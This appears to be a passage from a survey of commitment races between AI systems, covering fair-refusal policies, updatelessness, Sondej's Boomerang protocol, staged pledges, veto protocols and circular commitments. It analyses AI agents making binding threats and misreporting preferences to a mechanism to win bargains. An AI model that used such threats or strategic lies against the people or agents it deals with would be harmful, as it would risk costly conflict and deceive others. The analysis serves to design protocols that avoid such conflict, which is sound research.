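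A delay in verifying commitments can cause the same result. Suppose two AI systems are contesting a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Verifying the other system's lock takes a week. One system locks in its demand on Monday, and the other does so on Wednesday, before it can verify the first lock. By the following Wednesday, each is certain that the other will demand 60%, for a total of 120%, but neither demand can be changed, even though both commitments are now fully transparent. A rule that commitments become binding only after a waiting period would target this delay.

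### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

The best-known argument against taking commitment races seriously uses the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide 100 units, and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. A responder who accepts anything gives the proposer a reason to demand 99. But a responder who refuses every demand above 50 loses the whole deal over small disagreements.

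Another policy lies between these two. A responder who considers 50 fair can accept a higher demand $D$ with probability just under $50/D$ and refuse otherwise. If the proposer demands 60, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less than $60\times\tfrac56=50$ on average, which the table rounds to 50.

| Demand | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
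|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 5/6 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 75 | 2/3 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 5/9 | 50 | 5.6 |

A proposer who knows the policy asks for 50, because any higher demand earns less on average. The responder doesn't have to commit first, because a proposer who committed years ago to demanding 60 still averages just under 50. The policy also makes honest disagreements about fairness less damaging. If the system that wanted 66.7 units met a responder that considered 50 fair, their talks would fail a quarter of the time, which is much better than a certain war. On this view, only agents that respond foolishly to commitments get into commitment races.

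The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a stricter version in 1984, in which people can see one another's dispositions. Someone who always carries out threats could enslave the others, but would have no reason to threaten a person known to ignore threats. In Parfit's example of how this can go wrong, two people share an island and one of them has a bomb. He briefly forgets that the other now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and he carries out the threat.

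Defenders of such policies would refuse to give in even to a threat carved on a stone, because giving in would lead to more such stones. They make an exception for accidents. According to a comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an agent should by default swerve for a boulder if its willingness to swerve doesn't affect how many boulders it meets. In practice, the agent would have to tell a boulder from an opponent that has made itself look like one.

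### The opponent who expected someone else

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), calls probabilistic refusal the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only under assumptions he finds implausible. It works if virtually all capable agents adopt it and agree on what is fair, or if the opponent first learns of the policy and then makes the best reply. But to avoid being exploited, the responder has chosen a policy that doesn't depend on the opponent's. The opponent may have done the same and committed to an unfair demand, expecting to meet someone more compliant.

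The numbers above make this easy to see. Suppose a proposer believes that a share $f$ of responders accept anything and that the rest follow the Fair Policy. A demand for 90 then gives an average of roughly

$$90f+50(1-f)=50+40f.$$

Even a small share of compliant responders makes the demand worthwhile, because the Fair Policy leaves the proposer almost indifferent. The other responders could refuse more often to offset this. If a fifth of all responders are compliant, the rest must accept a demand for 90 less than 44% of the time to make it unprofitable. If half are compliant, the rest must accept less than 11% of the time. Once the proposer believes that more than five-ninths are compliant, the others can't deter the demand even by always refusing.

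DiGiovanni describes this as a confusion between two senses of "optimal". A strategy is optimal *ex post* if it turns out better than the alternatives, and *ex ante* if it was the best choice given what the agent knew at the time. When two agents fight, there is always a deal that both would have preferred, so the fight is wasteful ex post. Each agent may still have been right, given its beliefs, to risk a fight.

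An opponent can also use the Fair Policy's own tactic against it by committing to punish responders according to how far their idea of fairness differs from the opponent's. This gives responders a reason to adopt the opponent's idea. Each side is then trying to shape the other's incentives, and each succeeds only if the other adapts.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to doubt some optimists' view that highly intelligent agents will settle on a single bargaining method, as they would settle on the best method for most problems. First, agents could become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining well before they are arbitrarily good at it. Second, the best bargaining method depends on the opponents, so two systems that have dealt with different kinds of agents, or started with different beliefs about them, could each have learned a method that works well until they bargain with each other.

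### Committing before looking

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes the idea that agents have to hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The post argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before examining the other side's commitment. It also argues that simple agents that commit instantly aren't a serious threat, because they are either powerless, like actual stones, or made by a more intelligent agent, which is then the one really bargaining.

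If both agents follow this advice, they choose blindly, as in Chicken. But dividing a pie allows them to swerve partway. If each claims 49%, there is no conflict and almost no waste. The post also proposes a rule for small overlaps. Suppose each agent claims 51%. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with $x$ percent,

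$$x=49-\tfrac12(51-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=47.$$

A total overlap of 2 points costs them 6% of the pie.

The extra half-point is meant to deter greedy claims. Without it, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, since it would get 70% from an opponent who asked for only 30% and 49% from anyone else. With the penalty, the damage grows quickly. If the two systems that each demanded 60% had used this rule, the same calculation gives $x=40-\tfrac12(60-x)$, so each would keep 20% and together they would destroy 60% of the resource. The post relies on superintelligent agents to guess each other's claims well enough to avoid such large overlaps.

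Its author soon backed away from the claim in the title. A note dated 13 April gave the solution a 75% chance of working, the doubt being that an agent might imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced before committing. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had turned itself into a stone before that opponent could have known about the exception. Agents might make this exception because it seems harmless, as it can't encourage anyone to become a stone. Opponents that become stones without knowing about it would then benefit, and the race may return. The author still thought the rule could stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim.

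One reply to the post defends refusal on different grounds, arguing that it punishes an agent's decision to turn itself into a stone. If most stones turn out to be former bullies, other players will suspect every stone, and the trick will stop working. This argument is plausible in a large population where experience shapes expectations, but less so for a first encounter.

### Choosing as if one had not learned

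Updatelessness, the policy of choosing as if one had not yet learned certain facts, offers a more general reason not to hurry. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $1,000 if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, but a commitment to pay made before the toss is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even if it never made that commitment.

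Such an agent could postpone its decisions in a commitment race. When it has to act, it asks what it would have wanted to commit to at the outset, so learning that an opponent has committed doesn't automatically make it yield. DiGiovanni agrees that this might prevent blunders, such as a commitment made by an agent that never considered any other standard of fairness. But it would not prevent a clash between two updateless agents, because each ignores the other's demand when choosing its own, so they are playing simultaneous Chicken again. With the payoffs used earlier, daring is better than swerving if the other driver swerves with a probability above 8/11. If each driver initially puts that probability at 80%, both dare and both lose 100.

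Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, traces the difficulty to a trade-off. An agent that responds to what it learns about an opponent can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit that responsiveness. An agent that ignores what it learns keeps its bargaining power but risks the crash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed one of the decision theories in this family, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this but argued that the earlier self still has to decide which facts the later choice may depend on, and that no rule for deciding this is right under every belief about other agents. Updateless agents with different initial beliefs can therefore adopt policies that clash.

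A reader suggested letting agents respond to anything they work out by reasoning but not to what they observe, so that no agent would have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that this is safe only if the other agents also give up the advantage of committing before they think. The agents therefore face another problem of coordinating on one of several equilibria.

### How likely a disaster is

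Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems will avoid them too. A person can't decide on a whim to pursue revenge for life, but an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, and others could verify the change more easily than they can read a human mind. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. And people do fight costly wars, especially where no government can stop them.

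Greater intelligence won't necessarily help agents avoid commitment races. Soto points out that as a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not to beat a copy of themselves. More capable agents will find better ways to coordinate and to take a little more than their share, and Soto sees no strong reason to assume that the first effect will outweigh the second.

None of these sceptics expects disaster to be the normal outcome. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and wasn't certain that the problem is big. Soto thinks most deliberation is probably safe in practice. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. An agent also has less incentive to bully the more it expects opponents to resist.

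The optimists have shown that sensible policies exist and work well when both sides use them, but not that agents which commit separately, with different beliefs and ideas of fairness, will choose compatible policies. Some researchers have therefore set aside the search for a single correct bargaining policy and are working on rules that make commitments bind later and on ways to limit the damage after demands have clashed.

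## Protocols that delay when a commitment becomes binding

In the earlier example, two AI systems each locked in a demand for 60% of a resource because neither could verify the other's lock in time. Suppose instead that a lock becomes binding only after two weeks. One system publishes its demand on a Monday and the other on that Wednesday. Verification still takes a week, so both know about the clash by the following Wednesday, five days before the first demand binds. One of them can then back down, as long as deciding which one doesn't start a new race. Filip Sondej proposed rules for this in *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, a forum post listed with the date 30 May 2023 on LessWrong's *Commitment mechanisms* page.

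### The Boomerang rules

Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, which Sondej calls M. M could be a blockchain such as Ethereum or a powerful international body. It has to establish an agreed publication time for every commitment. Committing on M also has to be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere, because the protocol forbids some commitments that agents would like to make.

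The first rule is that a commitment stays tentative for a fixed period $T$ after publication and becomes binding at its freeze time:

$$\text{freeze time}=\text{publication time}+T.$$

Nobody can shorten the period, because agents would then race to end theirs first.

The second rule lets an agent revert its own commitment. Before the freeze time, the agent sends M a hash of its final decision to keep or revert. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and the computation can't feasibly be reversed. An opponent could still hash each possible decision and compare the results, so the agent adds random characters, called a salt, to the decision before hashing it. After the freeze time, the agent reveals the decision, and M rejects the commitment if the decision doesn't match the hash.

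A driver might want to prove before the freeze time that she has decided to keep her commitment, since this would in effect make it binding early. Sondej therefore gives anyone who learns the decision early the power to revert the commitment. If the driver shows her opponent the proof, he can use it to cancel her threat.

Under the third rule, an agent can base its decision on the decision about another commitment only if its own freeze time is later than that commitment's. The agent that committed first must therefore decide unconditionally, and the one that committed second can respond to that decision.

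Sondej's example uses the Chicken payoffs from before. The tentative period is one minute, and the cars would meet after three.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes "I dare". Her freeze time is 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't seen this yet and also publishes "I dare". His freeze time is 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob sends the hash of "If Alice keeps her commitment, I revert mine". |
| 0:55 | Alice sends the hash of "I keep my commitment". |
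| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. M makes her commitment binding and releases Bob from his. |

The steering wheels here come back like boomerangs, and each driver has one chance to catch theirs. Bob then swerves, so Alice gets 10 and he gets −20. With real steering wheels, both would have lost 100.

In a game this simple, each driver could have published "I dare unless someone committed before me". Sondej points out that writing such a condition requires knowing beforehand which commitments would clash. During a tentative period, agents can study what the others have published, which matters more when there are many agents or when their actions have complicated consequences.

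### A worked analysis of the decision stage

Sondej argues informally that Bob will yield, and the decision stage is small enough to check this. Alice can keep or revert, and Bob can keep, revert, or revert only if Alice keeps. Because of the hashes, each decides without seeing the other's decision. If both revert, they play Chicken without commitments. This is assumed to give each of them −20, which is the payoff if both swerve and the average payoff if both play the randomised equilibrium. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

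| | Bob keeps | Bob reverts | Bob reverts only if Alice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice keeps** | −100, −100 | 10, −20 | 10, −20 |
| **Alice reverts** | −20, 10 | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |

Bob's conditional choice gives him −20 if Alice keeps and 10 if she reverts. Keeping gives him −100 if she keeps and 10 if she reverts, and reverting always gives him −20. The conditional choice is never worse than either alternative and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates both. If Alice expects Bob to choose it, she gets 10 by keeping and −20 by reverting, so she keeps.

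It is also a Nash equilibrium for Alice to revert and Bob to keep. Alice gets −20 and would get −100 by keeping, while Bob already has the highest payoff in the game, so neither gains by changing alone. The driver who committed second can therefore also win. Bob doesn't have to keep for certain. If he keeps with probability $k$ and otherwise makes the conditional choice, Alice gets $10-110k$ on average by keeping. When $k$ is above 3/11, this is less than the −20 she gets by reverting.

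The second equilibrium depends on Bob being sure that Alice will revert. If he thinks she will keep with probability $\epsilon$, then keeping lowers his expected payoff by $80\epsilon$ compared with the conditional choice, with no offsetting gain. Sondej also expects the order of commitment to be a focal point, since both drivers know who committed first and only Bob can make his decision conditional. This improves on ordinary Chicken, where neither driver has a better claim to win, but the rules still don't require Bob to yield.

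The second rule also has a loophole. Suppose both drivers have hashed "I keep". If Alice reveals first, Bob can reveal something that doesn't match his hash. M then rejects his commitment, and he is free to swerve. This avoids the crash, but whoever reveals first wins, so the drivers race to reveal once the freeze times have passed. M could close the loophole by treating a missing or mismatched decision as a decision to keep. Sondej did foresee a similar race to send the hash, since a very early hash would suggest that the agent won't revert. His remedy is to accept hashes only after part of the tentative period has passed.

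### Buying out the first committer

The drivers chose their commitments so far in a second or two, and they may soon think of something better. In Sondej's second timeline, Bob realises at 0:37 that they could both stop, with Bob publicly declaring Alice the braver driver and paying her 1. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

Alice can't safely accept Bob's offer under the first three rules. To accept, she would have to revert her commitment, and her decision can't depend on a commitment that freezes after hers. Bob could then ignore his offer and dare.

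A fourth rule lets Bob permit Alice to make her decision depend on his later commitment, and lets her refuse. The right to refuse protects her because her inability to respond to Bob pressures him to swerve.

Bob publishes his offer as a new commitment, with a freeze time of 1:37. At 0:55 Alice sends the hash of "If Bob keeps his offer, I revert my commitment to dare". At 1:31 Bob sends the hash of his decision to keep the offer, and he reveals the decision at 1:39. M then binds him to the deal and releases Alice from her commitment to dare. Bob has no reason to back out at 1:31, because Alice would then be bound to dare and he would get −20.

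The timeline contains a slip. Bob still reverts his original commitment only if Alice keeps hers, so when she reverts hers under the deal, he is bound both to dare and to stop. He can avoid this by reverting his original commitment unconditionally.

The deal raises the drivers' total payoff by 20, of which Alice gets only 1. She might reject offers in the hope of a better one, and reject one too late for Bob to make another. Sondej suggests a deadline for offers and a short wait before any rejection, so that both drivers know which offer is the last. If Alice cares only about her payoff, she then accepts any offer that gives her more than 10, and Bob keeps almost the whole gain. If she sometimes refuses unfair offers, as in the Ultimatum Game, she may do better but risks losing the deal. The fourth rule can also produce commitments that depend on each other in a circle, which need their own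 rules.

### Commitments made outside the system

A reader of Sondej's post objected that a revocable commitment is only a statement of intent, and that Alice would be better off with a binding one. Another reader replied that Alice loses nothing, because her commitment becomes binding before Bob's does. Only Bob, who committed before hearing about Alice's commitment, has a reason to change his mind.

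The reply is right if Alice knows that she is first. But when both drivers are about to commit at nearly the same moment, neither knows who is first. Suppose both use M, each is equally likely to be first, and the first one wins. Each then averages −5. If Alice instead binds herself irrevocably outside M while Bob uses it, he learns of this during his tentative period and reverts, so she gets 10, but if both commit outside M, they crash.

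| | Bob uses M | Bob commits elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses M** | −5, −5 | −20, 10 |
| **Alice commits elsewhere** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

This game is Chicken again, with a milder result if both drivers swerve. The race has moved to the choice of where to commit. For both drivers to use M in equilibrium, committing elsewhere must lower a driver's payoff by at least 15 more than committing on M does.

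Sondej considers this the hardest part of the proposal. He hopes for a network effect, in which everyone uses M because everyone else does, beginning with a few of the most important players. He would rather start early, since agents should accept the rules more readily before they know who will have the advantage. Users of M could also penalise anyone who commits elsewhere. But punishing others harms the punisher too, so each user would prefer to leave it to someone else. Punishment also works best against clear-cut commitments such as smart contracts. The sceptical reader's examples of real commitments include public announcements, contracts with third parties and not bringing any money, and the last of these seems hard to ban.

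### The race that remains

Boomerang doesn't remove the motive to commit early that *The Commitment Races problem* describes. Sondej aims for a single race at the very beginning, after which speed no longer matters. In the example, the driver who is first gets 10 instead of −20, so raising the chance of being first from 50% to 60% gains a driver 3 on average. Bargaining can correct a hasty choice, but Alice still bargains from the stronger position.

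Rewarding the first to commit also gives power to whoever records the order. Bob, for example, would gain by paying any bribe below 30 to put his timestamp ahead of Alice's. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operator who arranges transactions into a blockchain's blocks already has this power. The operator can see what others have submitted, simulate the results, and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs. Sun and colleagues also expect AI agents to compete to move first, for example by disrupting the network so that a rival's commitment doesn't arrive.

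Reputation creates another problem. When Bob is second and Alice keeps her commitment, he loses 80 by keeping his too, but the crash may persuade later opponents to revert when he is second. He gains 30 each time they do, so three such encounters more than make up for the loss. Sondej considers making everyone anonymous, but this would also destroy good reputations. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents would not work, because a new identity would then be a sign of ruthlessness.

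### Hidden decisions and readable programs

Sondej describes a way around Boomerang, which depends on secrecy. Bob announces that he will keep his commitment, then pays a proxy to choose the salt and send the hash in his name. Only the proxy knows the salt, so nobody else can prove that they know the hashed decision, which they would have to do to revert the commitment. If the proxy is known to be reliable, Alice believes Bob's announcement. Sondej leaves open how to prevent this.

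A program that others can read has the same effect without a proxy. Suppose Bob's program will decide to keep his commitment whatever Alice does. Alice can't guess the salt, but she can predict the decision by reading the program, and her best reply is to revert. The equilibrium in which the second committer wins was fragile because Bob had to be sure of Alice's decision. Now he has good reason to be sure, because she can see that they would crash if she kept hers. If her program also keeps its commitment regardless, and neither author anticipated this, they crash, as stubborn programs do in the ordinary program game.

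M could treat reading someone's code as learning their decision early. Each driver could then cancel the other's commitment, which would return them to ordinary Chicken.

Private randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Bob's readable program keeps with probability 0.3 and otherwise makes the conditional choice. Alice can't predict the decision, but keeping gives her −23 on average, so she still reverts. Sondej's alternative to hashing is for M to publish a random number at the freeze time and require every decision to include it. No valid decision could then exist before the freeze time, but a program's text would still show what it would decide.

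This tension will probably grow. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that computer systems could become much better at making their internal workings legible to one another, and they see this as an advantage because it makes more efficient agreements possible. One reader of Sondej's post made a related exception for a Bob who is "verifiably updateless", but verifying this requires seeing how Bob decides.

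The two approaches can be partly reconciled, because only some decisions need to be secret. If Bob's program will revert whenever Alice keeps, letting her read it does no harm. She can then keep her commitment with more confidence, which is the purpose of the protocol. The dangerous decision is Bob's unconditional refusal to yield. When two commitments clash, M could require the later committer to show that its hashed decision contains no such refusal. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing anything else about the decision.

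But M controls only the commitments that agents make on it. If Bob's own code makes him drive straight whether or not M has released him, that code is a commitment outside the system. M would have to verify the program that drives the car, not only the message it sends. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that cryptographic proofs of a neural network's computation were possible for networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, with a 10- to 20-fold overhead in running time. They add that agents may refuse to share their parameters for privacy or commercial reasons.

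### Tossing a coin without a referee

If M drew lots to order all commitments published within the same minute, a faster connection would give no advantage within that minute. The drivers would still average −5 each. They could also settle Chicken by tossing a coin before anyone commits, if they had a coin that neither could rig.

Alice and Bob can use a hash to settle who swerves in a game of Chicken, in place of the sealed envelopes in Kalai and colleagues' version. Alice chooses 0 or 1 and sends Bob a salted hash of it. Bob replies openly with 0 or 1, and Alice then reveals her number. If the numbers match, Alice dares and Bob swerves. Otherwise, Bob dares and Alice swerves. Bob chooses without knowing Alice's number, and the hash prevents her from changing it afterwards. If Alice refuses to reveal her number, she has to count as the loser. The method assumes that neither player has already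 irreversibly committed to daring.

Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin solved a harder version of this problem in 2000. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets 4 if both swerve and 0 if both dare and crash. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If a public coin toss decides who dares, each driver averages 3. A trusted mediator could raise that average to 3⅓ by choosing with equal probability among "both swerve" and the two outcomes in which one driver dares, then telling each driver only their own action.

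This works only if the advice is private. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so either action has an average payoff of 2.5 and the driver gains nothing by disobeying. If the driver knew that both had been told to swerve, the driver could get 5 instead of 4 by daring.

Cryptography can replace the mediator. Alice shuffles the three pairs of actions, encrypts every action separately and sends Bob the list. He picks one pair, re-encrypts Alice's action so that she can't recognise it, and adds a secret number to his own. Alice decrypts both, reads her action and returns the other result to Bob, who subtracts his secret number to get his action. Neither sees the other's action.

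The method assumes that the drivers can't break the encryption. It also needs zero-knowledge proofs that both followed the steps, which can take a lot of computation. If Alice stops after reading unwelcome advice, Bob dares, so she gets at most 1. In Sondej's version of Chicken, private advice would be no better than a coin toss, because a driver who swerves gets −20 whatever the other does.

### Pledges in small steps

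Another way to slow a race is to limit how much anyone can commit at once. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers players who can promise payments that depend on the outcome of a game. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises can make outcomes worse when players make them once, simultaneously and without limit. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a lopsided game of Chicken.

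| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row dares** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total is 3, when Row swerves and Column dares. But Row can promise to pay Column 20 if that outcome occurs, which changes the payoffs there to −19 for Row and 22 for Column. Row now does better by daring, whatever Column does. The promise therefore commits Row to daring, much as throwing out the steering wheel would, and Column swerves. Row gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but the total falls to 2.

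In Geffner and colleagues' protocol, players make binding pledges to pay one another or to burn money. They pledge over several rounds, and in each round no player can pledge more than a small amount per outcome. After every round they vote, and pledging continues only if all agree. Otherwise, they play the game with the pledges made so far. With a limit of 1, Row would need 12 rounds to make daring dominant in the game above, and Column could stop the process after the first.

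A series of small pledges can still be useful. In another example, both players get 0 if both choose A. If both choose B, Row gets 10 and Column gets −3. If their choices differ, both get −2. In each of six consecutive rounds, Row pledges to pay Column another 1 if both choose B. This brings the payoffs for that outcome to 4 for Row and 3 for Column. The players then stop pledging and both choose B. If either departs from the plan, they stop at once and both choose A. No single round of pledges is large enough to make A a bad reply to A, so this threat remains credible throughout.

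The general theorem applies to any finite game with a nondegenerate Nash equilibrium. If some division of the highest possible total payoff makes every player strictly better off than in that equilibrium, the staged protocol has an equilibrium that achieves this division, and the players would have reason to follow it from any point in the process. The nondegeneracy condition is needed because, in one counterexample, the starting equilibrium depends on ties between payoffs, so a single small pledge can destroy it. The theorem also assumes that players can transfer payoffs one for one and that someone enforces the pledges.

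In Sondej's Chicken, if the drivers start from the randomised equilibrium, which is worth −20 to each, the theorem allows almost any division of a total of −10. Row could dare and pay Column 15, so that both get −5, or the drivers could choose a split that heavily favours one of them. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may disagree over shares and suggest a default, such as splitting the gain equally. They also admit that players may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists. As with Boomerang, a driver can still make a much larger commitment elsewhere.

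### Agreements that need everyone's vote

Xiong also gives every player a veto, but over complete strategies rather than small pledges. In each round, the players announce in a fixed order which strategy they will commit to, then vote in the same order on whether to accept the announced strategies. If all accept, the strategies become binding, and anyone who deviates suffers a penalty worse than any outcome of the game. If anyone refuses, the announcements lapse and the next round begins. If the last round also fails, they play without commitments. Xiong models this on China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which took 18 rounds of negotiation.

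The veto makes it safe to propose cooperation. Suppose the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma move in turn and have one round to negotiate. If Row proposes to cooperate and Column proposes to defect, Row vetoes this and gets 1 instead of 0. Column therefore does better by proposing to cooperate, and each gets 3.

Xiong's proof extends this idea to many rounds. Any player can veto the first proposal and get the outcome of the remaining rounds, so an extra round never makes anyone worse off. If the remaining rounds would lead to an inefficient outcome, the extra round makes everyone strictly better off. A finite game has a limited number of outcomes, so these improvements must stop, and they can stop only at an efficient outcome. One more round than the number of outcomes is always enough to reach an efficient outcome.

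This proof applies to games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. It also assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is. Without that assumption, Xiong proves only that *some* equilibrium is efficient. For simultaneous games such as Chicken, he changes the protocol so that everyone suffers the penalty if they never agree.

In that version, whoever speaks first wins at Chicken. If Row announces "dare", Column can avoid a crash only by announcing "swerve", and both accept because the penalty is worse. Row gets 10 and Column gets −20. The protocol fixes the order, so the drivers can't race to speak first, but they now have reason to compete over who sets it. Drawing lots for the order would again give each driver −5 on average.

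Being able to take back a failed proposal seems to matter most in larger groups. In *Sequential Commitment Games* (2017), Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz studied games where players make irreversible commitments in a prescribed order. They showed that with two players, some order always leads to an efficient outcome if neither player is indifferent between outcomes, but that this result fails with four players.

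*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) lets two players commit in any order. In each period, they simultaneously choose whether to give up some of their actions, which slightly lowers their payoff, to wait, or to bind themselves to make no further commitments. In games where the players rank the matching outcomes the same way, the only equilibrium outcome is the best one for both, provided the players don't randomise when choosing their commitments. They can reach it without giving up any actions, because having the option to give them up is enough. The result doesn't extend to games in general, and it doesn't cover Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve.

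## Resolving circular commitments by reported preferences

Under the Boomerang protocol, Bob can let Alice's decision depend on his later one. If his decision also depends on hers, the commitments are circular. Suppose Alice sends "I revert if Bob reverts, otherwise I keep" and Bob sends the same with the names exchanged. Both commitments hold if Alice and Bob both revert or both keep, so M, the system that enforces the commitments, needs a way to choose between these outcomes.

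*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies the general version of this problem. Players commit to reaction functions, which specify an action for every combination of the others' actions. An outcome is a fixed point if each player's action is the one their function specifies. There can be several fixed points, as here, or none, as with the two shops that each promised to undercut the other. There is exactly one if no chain of conditions leads back to its starting point, because M can start with the players who condition on nobody, then settle those who depend only on them, and so on.

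The Boomerang protocol prevents circular commitments by letting a decision depend only on commitments that freeze earlier, but its exception for buyouts removes this guarantee. In an appendix to *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, Sondej suggests restoring it by having anyone who uses the exception give up the right to condition on commitments that freeze in between, though he isn't sure this is enough in complicated cases. More ambitiously, he suggests allowing circular commitments and choosing among the possible resolutions.

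Gudmundsson and Hougaard mostly avoid choosing among fixed points. They count a set of commitments as an equilibrium only if one of its fixed points is at least as good for every player as all the others. Two promises to match the other player meet this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The same promises don't meet it in a game where one match gives the players 1 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 1. For such cases, Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention that players could agree beforehand on a selection function, a rule that picks a fixed point mechanically.

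### What proof search would choose

Programs that search for proofs already contain a selection rule of this kind, although it ignores everyone's preferences. An author could write Alice's promise in two ways:

```
Version 1: if there is a proof that the other reverts: revert; else: keep
Version 2: if there is a proof that the other keeps: keep; else: revert
```

Versions 1 and 2 are DUPOC and CUPOD with "revert" in place of "cooperate". The results of Critch and colleagues imply that two copies of version 1 with large enough budgets both revert, and two copies of version 2 both keep.

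If Alice uses version 1 and Bob uses version 2, then Alice keeps and Bob reverts in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues designed. Alice promised to revert if Bob did, so this outcome isn't a fixed point of the original promises. Her program keeps because it can't prove that Bob will revert.

When both authors prefer that both revert, they can use version 1. Proof search is less useful when there are several resolutions and the authors rank them differently. If Alice's program will play its part only in her favourite resolution, and Bob's only in his, neither program can find the proof it is searching for, and both fall back on their defaults.

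### Reporting preferences to M

Sondej would have the agents state their preferences over the possible resolutions, and M would choose a Pareto-efficient one. If several are efficient, the earlier committers would probably take priority. If no resolution satisfies the circle, M would break the circle, probably again in favour of the earlier committers. He presents this as a sketch and says he is unsure about the details.

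An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob have made several buyout offers that depend on one another, and three resolutions satisfy all the conditions, paying Alice and Bob (11, −1), (5, 5) and (−1, 11). If M can't settle on one, each player gets −20. At first, M ignores who committed first and picks the resolution with the highest product of the players' reported gains over failure. This is Nash's bargaining solution applied to three options.

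| | (11, −1) | (5, 5) | (−1, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true gain | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| Bob's true gain | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| **Product, both truthful** | 589 | **625** | 589 |
| Alice's gain if she reports 11, −10 and −19 | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| **Product, Alice lies and Bob is truthful** | **589** | 250 | 31 |

If Alice and Bob report truthfully, M selects (5, 5). If Alice instead claims that the three resolutions are worth 11, −10 and −19 to her, M selects (11, −1), so she gains 6 and Bob loses 6.

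Alice can also get her favourite with a smaller lie. If she reports 11, 3 and −2, the products are 589, 575 and 558. Bob would have trouble spotting this, since her values are off by only 2 and 1. If he misreports his values in the same way, the products become 558, 529 and 558. The compromise now has the lowest score, and M has to break a tie between the two extremes.

Larger lies are riskier. Suppose M also rules out any resolution that a player reports as no better than failure. Each player might report truthfully, reject only the other's favourite, or reject everything except their own favourite. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

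| | Bob is truthful | Bob rejects (11, −1) | Bob accepts only (−1, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice is truthful** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | −1, 11 |
| **Alice rejects (−1, 11)** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | −20, −20 |
| **Alice accepts only (11, −1)** | 11, −1 | −20, −20 | −20, −20 |

This game has three pure-strategy equilibria, one for each resolution, and mutual honesty isn't one of them. The players reach (5, 5) in equilibrium only if each falsely rejects the other's favourite. These false rejections protect both players from the most aggressive report. The four corner cells of the table form a game of Chicken. If Alice can visibly commit to accepting only (11, −1), Bob's best reply is to report truthfully, and she gets 11. Both players therefore have a reason to race to commit to their reports.

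### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

M could try another formula, but Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem that limits what any formula can achieve. A rule is strategy-proof if no player can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The theorem covers any rule that turns the players' rankings into a single outcome, allows every possible ranking, and can select at least three outcomes. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, which always selects one particular player's favourite outcome.

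Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't help. If two reports with the same ranking led to different outcomes, any player with that ranking would prefer one of the outcomes and would make the report that leads to it, true or not. A strategy-proof rule can therefore use only the ranking, not the intensities that the product rule depends on.

For Alice and Bob, this rules out any method that can select each of the three resolutions, works for any preferences they might have, never rewards a lie and gives both of them a say. It doesn't imply that every lie helps the liar. Alice's lies worked because she knew roughly what Bob would report, and a player who knows less may be safer reporting honestly.

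The theorem does not apply to the simplest circle because it has only two resolutions. M could have both players revert if both report that they prefer this, and otherwise have both keep. A player's report then affects the outcome only when the other player reports a preference for reverting, and in that case a truthful report gives the player the outcome they prefer.

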